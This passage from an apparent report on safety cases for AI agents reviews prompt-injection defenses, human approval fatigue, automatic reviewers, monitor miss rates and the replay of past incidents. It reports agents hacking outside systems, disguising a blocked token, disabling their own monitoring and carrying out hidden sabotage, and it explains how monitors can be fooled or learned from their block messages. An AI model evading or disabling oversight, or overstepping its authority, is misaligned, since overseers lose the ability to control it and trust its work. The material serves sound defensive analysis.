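On AgentDojo, with a small OpenAI model, none of 949 attacks on SPA succeeded. With the label check switched off, four succeeded, all involving the same banking task, so planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The label check stopped the other four but lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because legitimate plans often pass outside data to important tools.

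The label check is most useful against false values in an otherwise correct plan, but AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions. So although the check doesn't look worthwhile from these figures, they aren't enough to judge it by. Girrens and Wang say their tests only weakly cover attacks planted in stored data. A company that wants to justify using the check despite its drawbacks would need to test it against such attacks.

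### APPA: what to do after a blocked call

Because labels only become stricter, an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to finish its task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that no further reading can unblock a call that failed a secrecy or trust requirement. The paper's system reports which approved steps would let the agent continue.

The agent may take four kinds of step. It may complete a missing earlier stage of the work, or get permission for that one call from a person or program the company has authorized. It may also use an approved program to transform the data, for example by removing names, or do the risky reading in a separate conversation branch, which APPA then discards.

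The branch works much like FIDES's yes-or-no questions. Suppose a support agent needs information from a public bug report. The agent first fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component name from a list. The branch then reads the report and returns only those fields. If the company has decided to trust answers of this form, the main conversation stays trusted.

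APPA checks a call against both the labels of what the agent has already read and the label that the call's result would have. The second check matters for tools that read and send data in one operation. For example, one test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. A system that checked only the labels from before the call would find nothing secret and allow the email.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 1,320 trials with APPA's protections, using three models and two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. With enforcement switched off on one benchmark, attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of trials. However, the 1,320 trials repeat only 44 different task designs. If vulnerability depends mostly on task design, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate for such tasks is about 7%, compared with about 0.2% for 1,320 independent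 trials.

In an experiment that removed parts of the system, the agent with one model completed 87% to 89% of the business tasks using the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the list of possible next steps. No attacks succeeded in any of these versions. So the system's security comes from the blocking rather than from the recovery features, which help the agent complete more tasks.

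The researchers also ran two versions of FIDES, and attackers succeeded against both in 26% to 35% of trials on the same business tasks. The researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves and did not include several of the rules that the tasks tested, such as sending a document to one exact recipient or performing an action only once. The results show that a label system gives little protection when its policies omit the relevant rule, but they don't show that FIDES is weak in general.

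| Design | What it guarantees if labels and policies are right | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Untrusted text cannot cause forbidden calls, and calls cannot send secret data directly to the wrong people | None, against 152 for an ordinary agent | About 50% with GPT-4o | Leaks through the agent's choice of actions; false content in permitted messages |
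| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the plan | 2.5%, against 17.5% with no defense | 27.5% | Whatever the policy for each tool fails to cover |
| SPA | The same, and no step in the plan breaks the secrecy or trust rule | None of 949, against 4 without the label check | 29.0% | Much legitimate work that uses outside data; attacks that wait in stored data are largely untested |
| APPA | A call that breaks a rule goes ahead only with specific, recorded permission | None of 1,320 | 64.2% to 91% | False values of a permitted form; mistakes by whoever grants permission |

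The benchmarks, models and policies differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the designs. AgentDojo has also become a weak test for newer models. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out because current leading models resist its standard attacks without any defense, so the attacks would fail whether or not a new defense worked.

### Permitted but false values

None of the four designs can check whether a permitted value is true. In FIDES's summary task, an email could instruct the second model to write an empty summary, and the planner would still send the message to the right person without breaking either rule. APPA can ensure that a severity level is one of five permitted words, but planted text can make the branch return "low" for a critical bug. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the company to decide whether to trust such a value.

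Even an answer limited to one bit, which is too small to contain an instruction, can decide whether a payment goes out. Suppose the release agent has a second model read a long test log and answer whether all tests passed. An outsider who can write to the log can affect the release by changing only that answer. The trust rule would block any release that depends on an untrusted answer, so the company would have to either block every release or trust an answer that an outsider can influence. It would do better to have an ordinary program run the tests and report the result without passing it through text that outsiders can write.

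An agent can make a bad decision even when it uses only fully trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, and showed the amounts and dates. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The agent broke no rule and the benchmark counted this as a success, even though the agent had acted on very little evidence.

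Trust labels also depend on people's judgment. The company might label a change to its software as trusted once an employee approves it. If a hurried employee approves harmful code, the label correctly records the approval and the release passes the trust rule. In a safety case, "no untrusted data influenced this release" therefore supports the claim that outsiders did not steer the agent around the approval process, but not the claim that the release is harmless.

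### Requirements that fixed rules can enforce

Many requirements don't need anything as elaborate as labels. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how far ordinary program code can enforce the rules that agents should follow. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Only seven (9%) had requirements precise enough to verify. Another 61% had no stated requirements, and 24% included only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

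They then examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks for an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an agent that handles medical records. Fixed rules could enforce 93 of them (74%).

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

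Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming a tool's arguments before running it. The other five needed labels or rules about the order of events. One simple check, which the gym's booking software lacked, confirms that the user cancelling a ticket is the person it belongs to.

The remaining 33 requirements fell into four groups. Some concerned tone or style, some prohibited making up information, and some set a procedure for the conversation, such as asking for personal details before trip details. The rest required common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and applying that rule requires judging what counts as asking.

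A company can sometimes rewrite such a requirement so that a program can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy is the right one. A safety case that relies on a fixed rule needs separate evidence that the rule is enforced and that it captures what people intended.

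Hong and colleagues also tested agents that had the rules only in their instructions. These agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. GPT-4o did so in 52% of the airline tasks, and the stronger GPT-5 in 20%. With the rules in code, the rate was zero by design, because the code rejects every call that breaks a rule.

The rules did not make the agents less useful. The share of tasks completed rose from 59% to 72% for the car assistant, and from 59% to 67% for medical records compared with the same tools without rules. It also rose on the airline tasks, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages help, because an agent that learns why a call failed can try a permitted alternative. By contrast, agents completed many fewer tasks under FIDES and SPA, probably because those systems' trust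 rules forbid a whole class of useful actions, while a check on who owns a ticket blocks only mistaken calls.

The 74% figure may not apply elsewhere. AI models wrote the medical requirements, and all three agents have narrow jobs and a limited set of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents contained verifiable rules that applied across tasks. The figure also gives every requirement equal weight, and the one that matters most to a company may be among the other 26%.

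The top claim in the release agent's safety case is that no harmful release reaches the public. No program can check for harm in general, so this claim has the same fault as a rule against anything "unsafe". But the company can turn parts of the claim into fixed rules. The broker could sign only files that the build system made from approved changes, and only after a separate program confirmed that the tests passed. The update server could send each new version to 1% of customers on the first day, to limit the damage from a harmful release that passed every other check.

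## Monitors and human approval

Some decisions require judgment and can't be made with fixed rules, such as whether a user who asked for a cleanup wanted a particular file deleted. Companies leave these decisions to a monitor, which may be a person who approves each action or a second AI model that reviews it.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

A monitor can record an action for later study, alert a person, or block the action before it takes effect. Blocking limits the agent directly, while records and alerts limit harm only if someone responds in time.

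OpenAI received an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. The on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found the agents using the package service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The tool worked, so testing its reliability would not have exposed the weakness in how staff responded. A safety case that relies on alerts also needs evidence that the people who receive them will stop the agent, and evidence of how quickly they will do it.

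How quickly staff must respond to an alert depends on how fast the harm spreads. If a company sends each software update to 1% of customers on the first day, and staff always act on an alert within that day, a harmful update reaches at most 1% of customers. If every customer gets the update within an hour, the alert is mostly useful for repairing the damage.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews their work after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. Outside those tests, it raised no alerts at the highest level, which is for rare and serious signs such as coherent scheming. OpenAI would see this result if no agent had schemed, or if the monitor could not detect scheming. The monitor did flag every case that employees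 reported separately, which is somewhat reassuring, although employees probably notice the more obvious cases.

Both companies have since added monitors that can intervene. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs ended. In August 2026 it described a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

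OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking actions one at a time may not be enough. When a scanner blocked one of its agents from using a login token, the agent disguised the token and carried on. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though OpenAI would not have approved the result. The company now has a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue.

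OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But one missed action was a command to stop every program the agent had permission to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it happened to time out.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

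A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Measuring attention requires planting a request that users should refuse.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic commissioned on human approval of permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

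The testers had none of their own code at risk, so people guarding real systems may be more careful. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline from early to late requests, because it was the same for both.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers caught six. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

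People seem to pay more attention to requests that are rarer and cover more. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. The company in our example would probably get better decisions by asking a manager to approve each release once, with a list of its changes, than by asking about every command.

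Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, which avoids approval requests altogether. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have in effect switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which prevents harm only if they notice a problem early enough.

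### Anthropic's automatic reviewer

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with a second AI model that can block actions. It handles each tool call in one of three ways:

- Tools that only read or search run without review.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer. A fast check clears most actions, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders any that the fast one flags.

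Anthropic designed the reviewer mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. It measured the reviewer's error rates on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees.

| | Overeager actions missed | Harmless calls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
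| Both checks | 17% | 0.4% |

The slower check cut wrongful blocks by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the number of actions it wrongly allowed. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user, or ends the program if no user is present.

Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times, each run includes 50 harmless tool calls, and the agent attempts one overeager action per 1,000 runs.

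| | Total | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless tool calls | 5,000,000 | 20,000 | 4,980,000 |

The reviewer stops 83 of 100 overeager actions. Only about one in 240 of its blocks is correct, so sending every block to a person would bring back approval fatigue. If blocks are returned to the agent instead, it usually needs just one more attempt.

The estimate of 17 misses per 100 overeager actions is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and the 95% range runs from about 9 to 30. The damage also varies, since a missed action might delete anything from an old branch of code to a production database.

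### Rare and deliberate harm

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions that an Anthropic employee refused or that someone flagged afterward, so it does not cover kinds of harm that nobody detected. The sample is also too small to reliably include rare events. If one overeager action in 1,000 were catastrophic, a sample of 52 would have only about a 5% chance of containing one.

Deliberate harm is a separate problem, because an agent or attacker trying to get past the reviewer can choose actions that look authorized. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, so the changes did more than fix known examples. Anthropic cautions that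 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

Results also depend on how clearly the user has defined the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the work unclear. It missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The reviewer did not check 36.8% of all the actions that changed something, because they were edits to project files. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Among the actions the reviewer did check, the miss rate was 70.3%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to their deliberately difficult tasks, and do not consider the two results contradictory.

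In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes the user has asked for the command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a deployment tool that also overwrote source code and a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. With that report, the reviewer blocked both commands. The system typically decided in about three seconds.

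A reviewer that checks for authorization would also have no reason to block a harmful version from the release agent, because publishing is that agent's job. A sandbox trial might reveal that the version deletes files, but not that it contains a backdoor that activates later.

Anthropic reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test, the lack of successful attacks in auto mode is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer helped.

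In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepts that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode does better than people who must constantly approve actions. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through, and he doubts that any such reviewer could recognize a malicious software package that the agent runs while following a project's setup instructions. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

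### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of three of the incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. None of these monitors had been active during the incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyberattacks, which can end a session | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
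| Auto mode, which blocks single actions | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, which reads reasoning and actions afterward | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of the attack's actions flagged | Would have flagged the incident |

Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior, but it gives no rates. It built the monitors after the incidents to detect this kind of failure, which gave them an advantage in catching it.

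The classifiers got a perfect score because they block hacking in general and were triggered by the instructions for the exercise, before the agent had done anything wrong. Even when given only the agent's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, including many on the permitted target. Anthropic leaves them off in hacking tests because they would stop the tests.

Auto mode's low block rate for the internal model probably has the opposite cause. Its instructions allow intended hacking exercises, and this transcript looked like one. A low block rate per action can still interrupt a long attack. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, at least one of ten actions would be blocked about half the time. Whether that prevents harm depends on what the agent does next. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company after a block, and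 the internal model rarely resumed its attack. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated, and so classified the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

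Removing the reasoning from what the monitor sees does not work in every case. The actions alone did not make the harm clear in the internal model's incident, and the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not realized that it was causing harm and written this down. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate whenever either raises an alert, but this would produce more false alarms.

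Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. It also withholds tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Without the tool results, however, the reviewer cannot tell, for example, whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

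Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful with some newer models. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI found in its tests a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models.

### Secrecy on both sides of the monitor

Confidentiality controls can weaken a monitor by hiding the agent from it. Many companies run security software that watches each employee's computer for suspicious activity. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which keeps the agent's code away from the rest of the computer, also prevents this software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. The logs can record an attack but can't raise an alert while it is happening.

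A company can recover some visibility by monitoring the points where the agent's requests leave the isolated environment. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through programs that enforce the file and network rules and can inspect the results. A broker could do the same for every request that uses a secret. Neither would show what the agent does to files inside its workspace.

Keeping a monitor's rules secret can also make it more effective, since an agent that doesn't know the rules cannot easily plan around them. The monitor's catch rate may then depend on a confidentiality control. A rate measured with agents that have never encountered the monitor may not hold for one that has learned the rules. OpenAI warns that a model working for long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. Anthropic uses a modified version of its new classifier during training to avoid rewarding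 models for evading it.

Agents can also learn the rules from the blocks. Auto mode tells the agent why it blocked an action, which helps an honest agent find a safer route but also helps a determined one work out what might pass. The limits of three consecutive blocks and 20 in total restrict how much the agent can learn by trying, just as an account lockout limits guesses at a four-digit PIN. To find out how much the monitor depends on secrecy, testers can give an agent the full rules and measure the catch rate again.

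A monitor with secret rules still fails if the agent can switch it off. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company in our example should therefore run the release agent's monitor under an account that the agent cannot change, and configure the broker to sign nothing while the monitor is not responding.

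## Where safety arguments confuse the two, and how to repair them

A safety case can use accurate evidence from any of the safeguards covered so far and still be wrong, because the evidence supports a different claim. Safety engineers documented this problem well before anyone wrote safety cases for AI. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports that two reviewers searched three published safety cases for faulty reasoning. They found 29 faults in a case for flying aircraft over Europe with less vertical distance between them, 14 in a preliminary case for European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

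Of the 29 faults in the aircraft case, 16 were of the type "using the wrong reasons", meaning that the evidence did not support the claim it was attached to. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that someone had specified parts of the training, which would be equally true of a badly designed course. Fifteen of the 16 faults repeated the same inference.

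Only 4 of the 29 faults were spotted by both reviewers. This is partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances. But each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different ones. Careful readers can evidently miss a gap in an argument, so it is safer for the writer of a safety case to state each warrant than to rely on reviewers to notice a missing one.

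### Four faulty steps

Greenwell and colleagues later sorted 33 fallacies into eight categories. The table lists four argument steps that confuse confidentiality controls with behavioral controls, along with the fallacy each most resembles.

| Evidence | Claim | Missing warrant | Closest fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never sees the key | It cannot misuse the service that the key opens | Misusing the service requires seeing the key | Omission of key evidence |
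| The model lacks certain knowledge | The agent cannot do a harmful task | The task requires that knowledge, and the agent cannot get it while working | Oversimplification: treating a simplified version of a system as the real one |
| The agent runs in isolation | The company can relax its other safeguards | Isolation alone prevents every harm that the other safeguards prevented | Fallacious composition: ignoring how the parts of a system affect each other |
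| The agent behaved well in tests it did not recognize | It will behave well in use | The tests resemble the work it will do | Unrepresentative sample |

In each row, the evidence can be true while the claim is false. The doubt that breaks the step from evidence to claim is an undercutting defeater, and a writer can find it by asking what would happen if the missing warrant were false. Adding a premise with its own evidence can make each step sound.

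The argument that an agent can't cause a particular harm because it never sees the key is sound if nobody who holds the key will use it for a harmful request and the agent has no other way to cause that harm. If a broker holds the key, the safety case has to show which requests the broker rejects.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, avoids the mistake. Anthropic argues that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, and it assesses these two conditions separately. Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" (the actions open to the model) to rule out any of the six routes to harm it considers. Anthropic therefore also needs evidence about what the model tends to do and whether monitoring would catch harmful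 actions.

**The model lacks certain knowledge.** This step is sound if the warrant in the table holds. Testers can check the warrant by giving the complete agent, with its tools, the harmful task in a safe environment. Testing only the model's memory covers a simplified version of the system.

**The agent runs in isolation.** To justify relaxing other safeguards, a company would have to show that isolation covers every harm those safeguards covered, and that it still holds once they are gone. The second condition is easy to overlook. If agents make ten escape attempts a year and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the company should expect 0.01 escapes a year. Suppose the other safeguards had been reducing the number of attempts a hundredfold, as OpenAI's prompt and surrounding software could do in its hacking tests. Removing them would raise the expected number of escapes to one a year, even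 with the same sandbox.

OpenAI reduced its safeguards for a different reason, so its account does not contain this faulty step. Anthropic's April report describes a related gap. Anthropic's main automated monitoring covered only a minority of the agents' work in sandboxes and left out most evaluations, though the company logged most of those for later study. The passage does not give isolation as the reason for the gap, so it is not an example of the faulty step either. But a failure of isolation could go unnoticed in the work that this monitoring did not cover.

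A company can also forget to mention that it has relaxed a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months, and it downgraded its own safety verdict from February. Any safety case that relies on filters needs to list where they are off.

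**The agent behaved well in tests it did not recognize.** This step holds only if the tests cover the situations the agent will meet in use and the agent treats real work as real. Mythos 5 did not always do so. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's admission that the model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation."

Anthropic's April report supplies much of the evidence for this premise. The main evidence is monitored use of the model by Anthropic's staff, which is real work and so cannot be a test that the model recognizes. Anthropic admits that this work may be less varied and less hostile than its tests. To study more extreme situations, it suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested and checked whether the model's behavior changed. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, and the effects on deception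 and power-seeking were limited. However, Anthropic did not do this in its most realistic tests, and it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal hidden misbehavior.

Anthropic had also trained a model to misbehave to test its auditing methods. The model added faults to code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, but monitoring caught it. Anthropic notes that a model like this would do no harm in its current internal work, but that a new tool or way of running agents might change that. Similarly, if the company tested the release agent without a memory and later let it keep notes between releases, the tests would no longer cover how it works.

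### The CSIRO classification

Some confusion begins with how people classify safeguards. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases. Their "capability-limited" category covers claims that a system is safe because its abilities are limited. They call these limits "control-based" when they come from controls outside the model and "intrinsic" when they come from the model itself.

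| Limit | Their group | Their example, in brief | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation | Control-based | Cannot directly command industrial equipment | What the agent does |
| Access | Control-based | Cannot connect to outside databases or the internet | MIXED: both |
| Tool use | Control-based | Can run only approved tools | MIXED: mainly what it does |
| Modality | Control-based | Handles text but not images, audio or video | MIXED: what it takes in and what it produces |
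| Knowledge | Intrinsic | Cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base | What it can learn |
| Goals | Intrinsic | Cannot start tasks without a human instruction | What the agent does |

Lee and colleagues classify limits by where they are rather than by what they restrict, so the last column is not part of their classification. Their approach helps separate enforced limits from trained dispositions. For example, a refusal counts as intrinsic if it comes from the model and as control-based if it comes from a filter around the model. But a writer using the classification could miss that evidence for a limit on knowledge will not support a claim about actuation. Lee and colleagues recommend the same evidence for all six, either inspecting the mechanism or testing it against attacks.

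Their treatment of refusals does contain a confusion. The example of an intrinsic argument begins with the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm", however anyone modifies or uses it, followed by a semicolon and the claim that safety training makes the model refuse in the scenarios tested. If the second claim is meant to support the first, it fails, because a model that refuses may still have the ability, and further training can remove the refusals. The semicolon could instead separate two examples, but the confusion is clearer in a summary table, where built-in properties such as refusal are said to "inherently prevent unsafe actions". The table classes this reasoning as deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, even though refusal only makes an unsafe action less likely.

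Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues are more careful. They say that their categories may overlap and that intrinsic arguments also need tests of how the model behaves. In their example of a control argument, they grant that the system could cause serious harm, then give the premises for why it would not: controls stop it from using the ability, nobody will modify it to remove the restriction, and nobody will steal the model. A reviewer can check each premise separately, which is not possible in the refusal example.

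### What inability arguments show

An inability argument is strongest when it covers every way of causing a harm, but developers of the most capable models can seldom make one that broad. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to do all the tasks on its six routes to harm if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and chances to retry after failing. In its report, Anthropic therefore argued more narrowly that the model could not do these tasks reliably without being noticed.

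SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a hidden side task, and measures how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. When writing out long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. In another test, none of Anthropic's recent models could reliably keep a password secret over long conversations with a second model that tried to extract it. Both results are evidence about what a model can hide from the company, not about confidentiality controls, which limit what the company lets the model learn.

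The step from "it cannot hide" to "it cannot cause harm" assumes that people will notice the harmful action and stop or reverse it in time. Anthropic accepts that the argument depends on this, and describes its after-the-fact monitoring as a defense against threats it can recover from. The assumption is reasonable for a scheme that takes weeks, but much less so for a deletion that takes one second, because the agent doesn't need to hide an action that is already complete.

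Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 uses inability even more narrowly. Its third main claim is that the model cannot undermine Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. If that is true, Anthropic has reason to trust the assessment's results. The claim does not cover whether the model could cause harm, which the other claims address.

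### When the safeguard depends on the agent's ignorance

The April report does, in one case, infer what a model will do from what it knows. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents had gaps, and a model that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of them. Anthropic nevertheless treats the gaps as a fixed loss of coverage rather than as something Mythos Preview would exploit. Mythos Preview did not name these gaps when asked to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses, and Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to exploit them competently unless its prompt contains the details.

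This inference is legitimate because Anthropic states the premise it depends on, that exploiting the gaps reliably requires knowing about them. Anthropic also states what could undermine it. The safeguards rely considerably on "security by obscurity", so they would work less well if someone had planted the missing details in the model's training data. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, and left the details out of the public report partly to keep them out of future training data.

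Tests by METR, the independent evaluator, give some evidence of how much the safeguard depends on this ignorance. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The current version largely withstood 7.5 of 10 groups of moderately difficult human attacks (counting partial success as half), but it caught about 0% of attacks that used the person's best strategy. It scored 14 out of 15 on attacks written by a model that had been given varying amounts of detail about that strategy. Knowing the right strategy was therefore enough for a skilled person to defeat the monitor, but usually not for the model. The model's failure to do so supports Anthropic's argument better than the model's guesses do, since a model that knew about the gaps might not have revealed them. Both tests would need to be repeated for a more capable model.

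### When no evidence of harm counts as evidence

Developers often report that they looked for a kind of misbehavior and did not find it. Greenwell and colleagues say a writer is "arguing from ignorance" when the only support given for a claim is that nothing has contradicted it. They do not count the argument as a fallacy if the writer cites a thorough enough search for contrary evidence.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report depends heavily on such a search. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that reconstructs the argument, says its most important claim is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." Covert capabilities are abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. If the models lack them, misbehavior would probably have left signs, so the absence of signs is evidence against misbehavior. Many of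 the argument's other claims therefore depend on this one, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities is probably true for now. He objects to the evidence because it comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might recognize a test and hide them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz also points out that the company did not notice its agents' unintended internet access until OpenAI's disclosures prompted a search of old records. The agents in those incidents did not try to conceal anything, so the incidents do not show that the models have covert capabilities. But misbehavior can go unnoticed even when agents don't hide it, which is a separate defeater.

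A further assumption in the April report is that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Anthropic supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and is then

(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

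which approaches about 37% as n grows. Anthropic concludes that, even at this rate, the model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. That is correct, but it is not the claim that the monitors need. For large n, the possibilities are:

| Number of attacks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Exactly one | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

The model attacks at least once in 63% of cases, and in 58% of those it attacks only once. At lower attack rates, single attacks make up an even larger share. The calculation therefore does not show that a first attack will probably be followed by another. It would if the model attacked often enough. At five expected attacks, only about 3% of the cases with any attack would have just one. The argument needs a lower limit on how often a misaligned model would attack, and good behavior so far cannot establish that limit.

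According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, repeated attempts are also the first of four steps in one of the August report's arguments. The other steps are that some attempts will occur where monitors can see them, that the monitors will detect at least one, and that Anthropic will then limit the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 66% chance that all four held.

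Anthropic's conclusions have become more cautious. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), published with an independent review by METR, Anthropic judged the risk of misaligned actions contributing to catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible." In April 2026 it still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. By September it had changed its rating to "low rather than very low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. In safety-case terms, the incidents were defeaters that the company could not fully answer.

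### The release agent, with numbers

The same repair works for the release agent's safety case. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent performs 50,000 runs a year and asks the broker to sign a harmful file in one run out of 10,000. The company should then expect five harmful requests a year. Keeping the key secret does not change this number. If the broker signs everything, five harmful files a year receive a valid signature.

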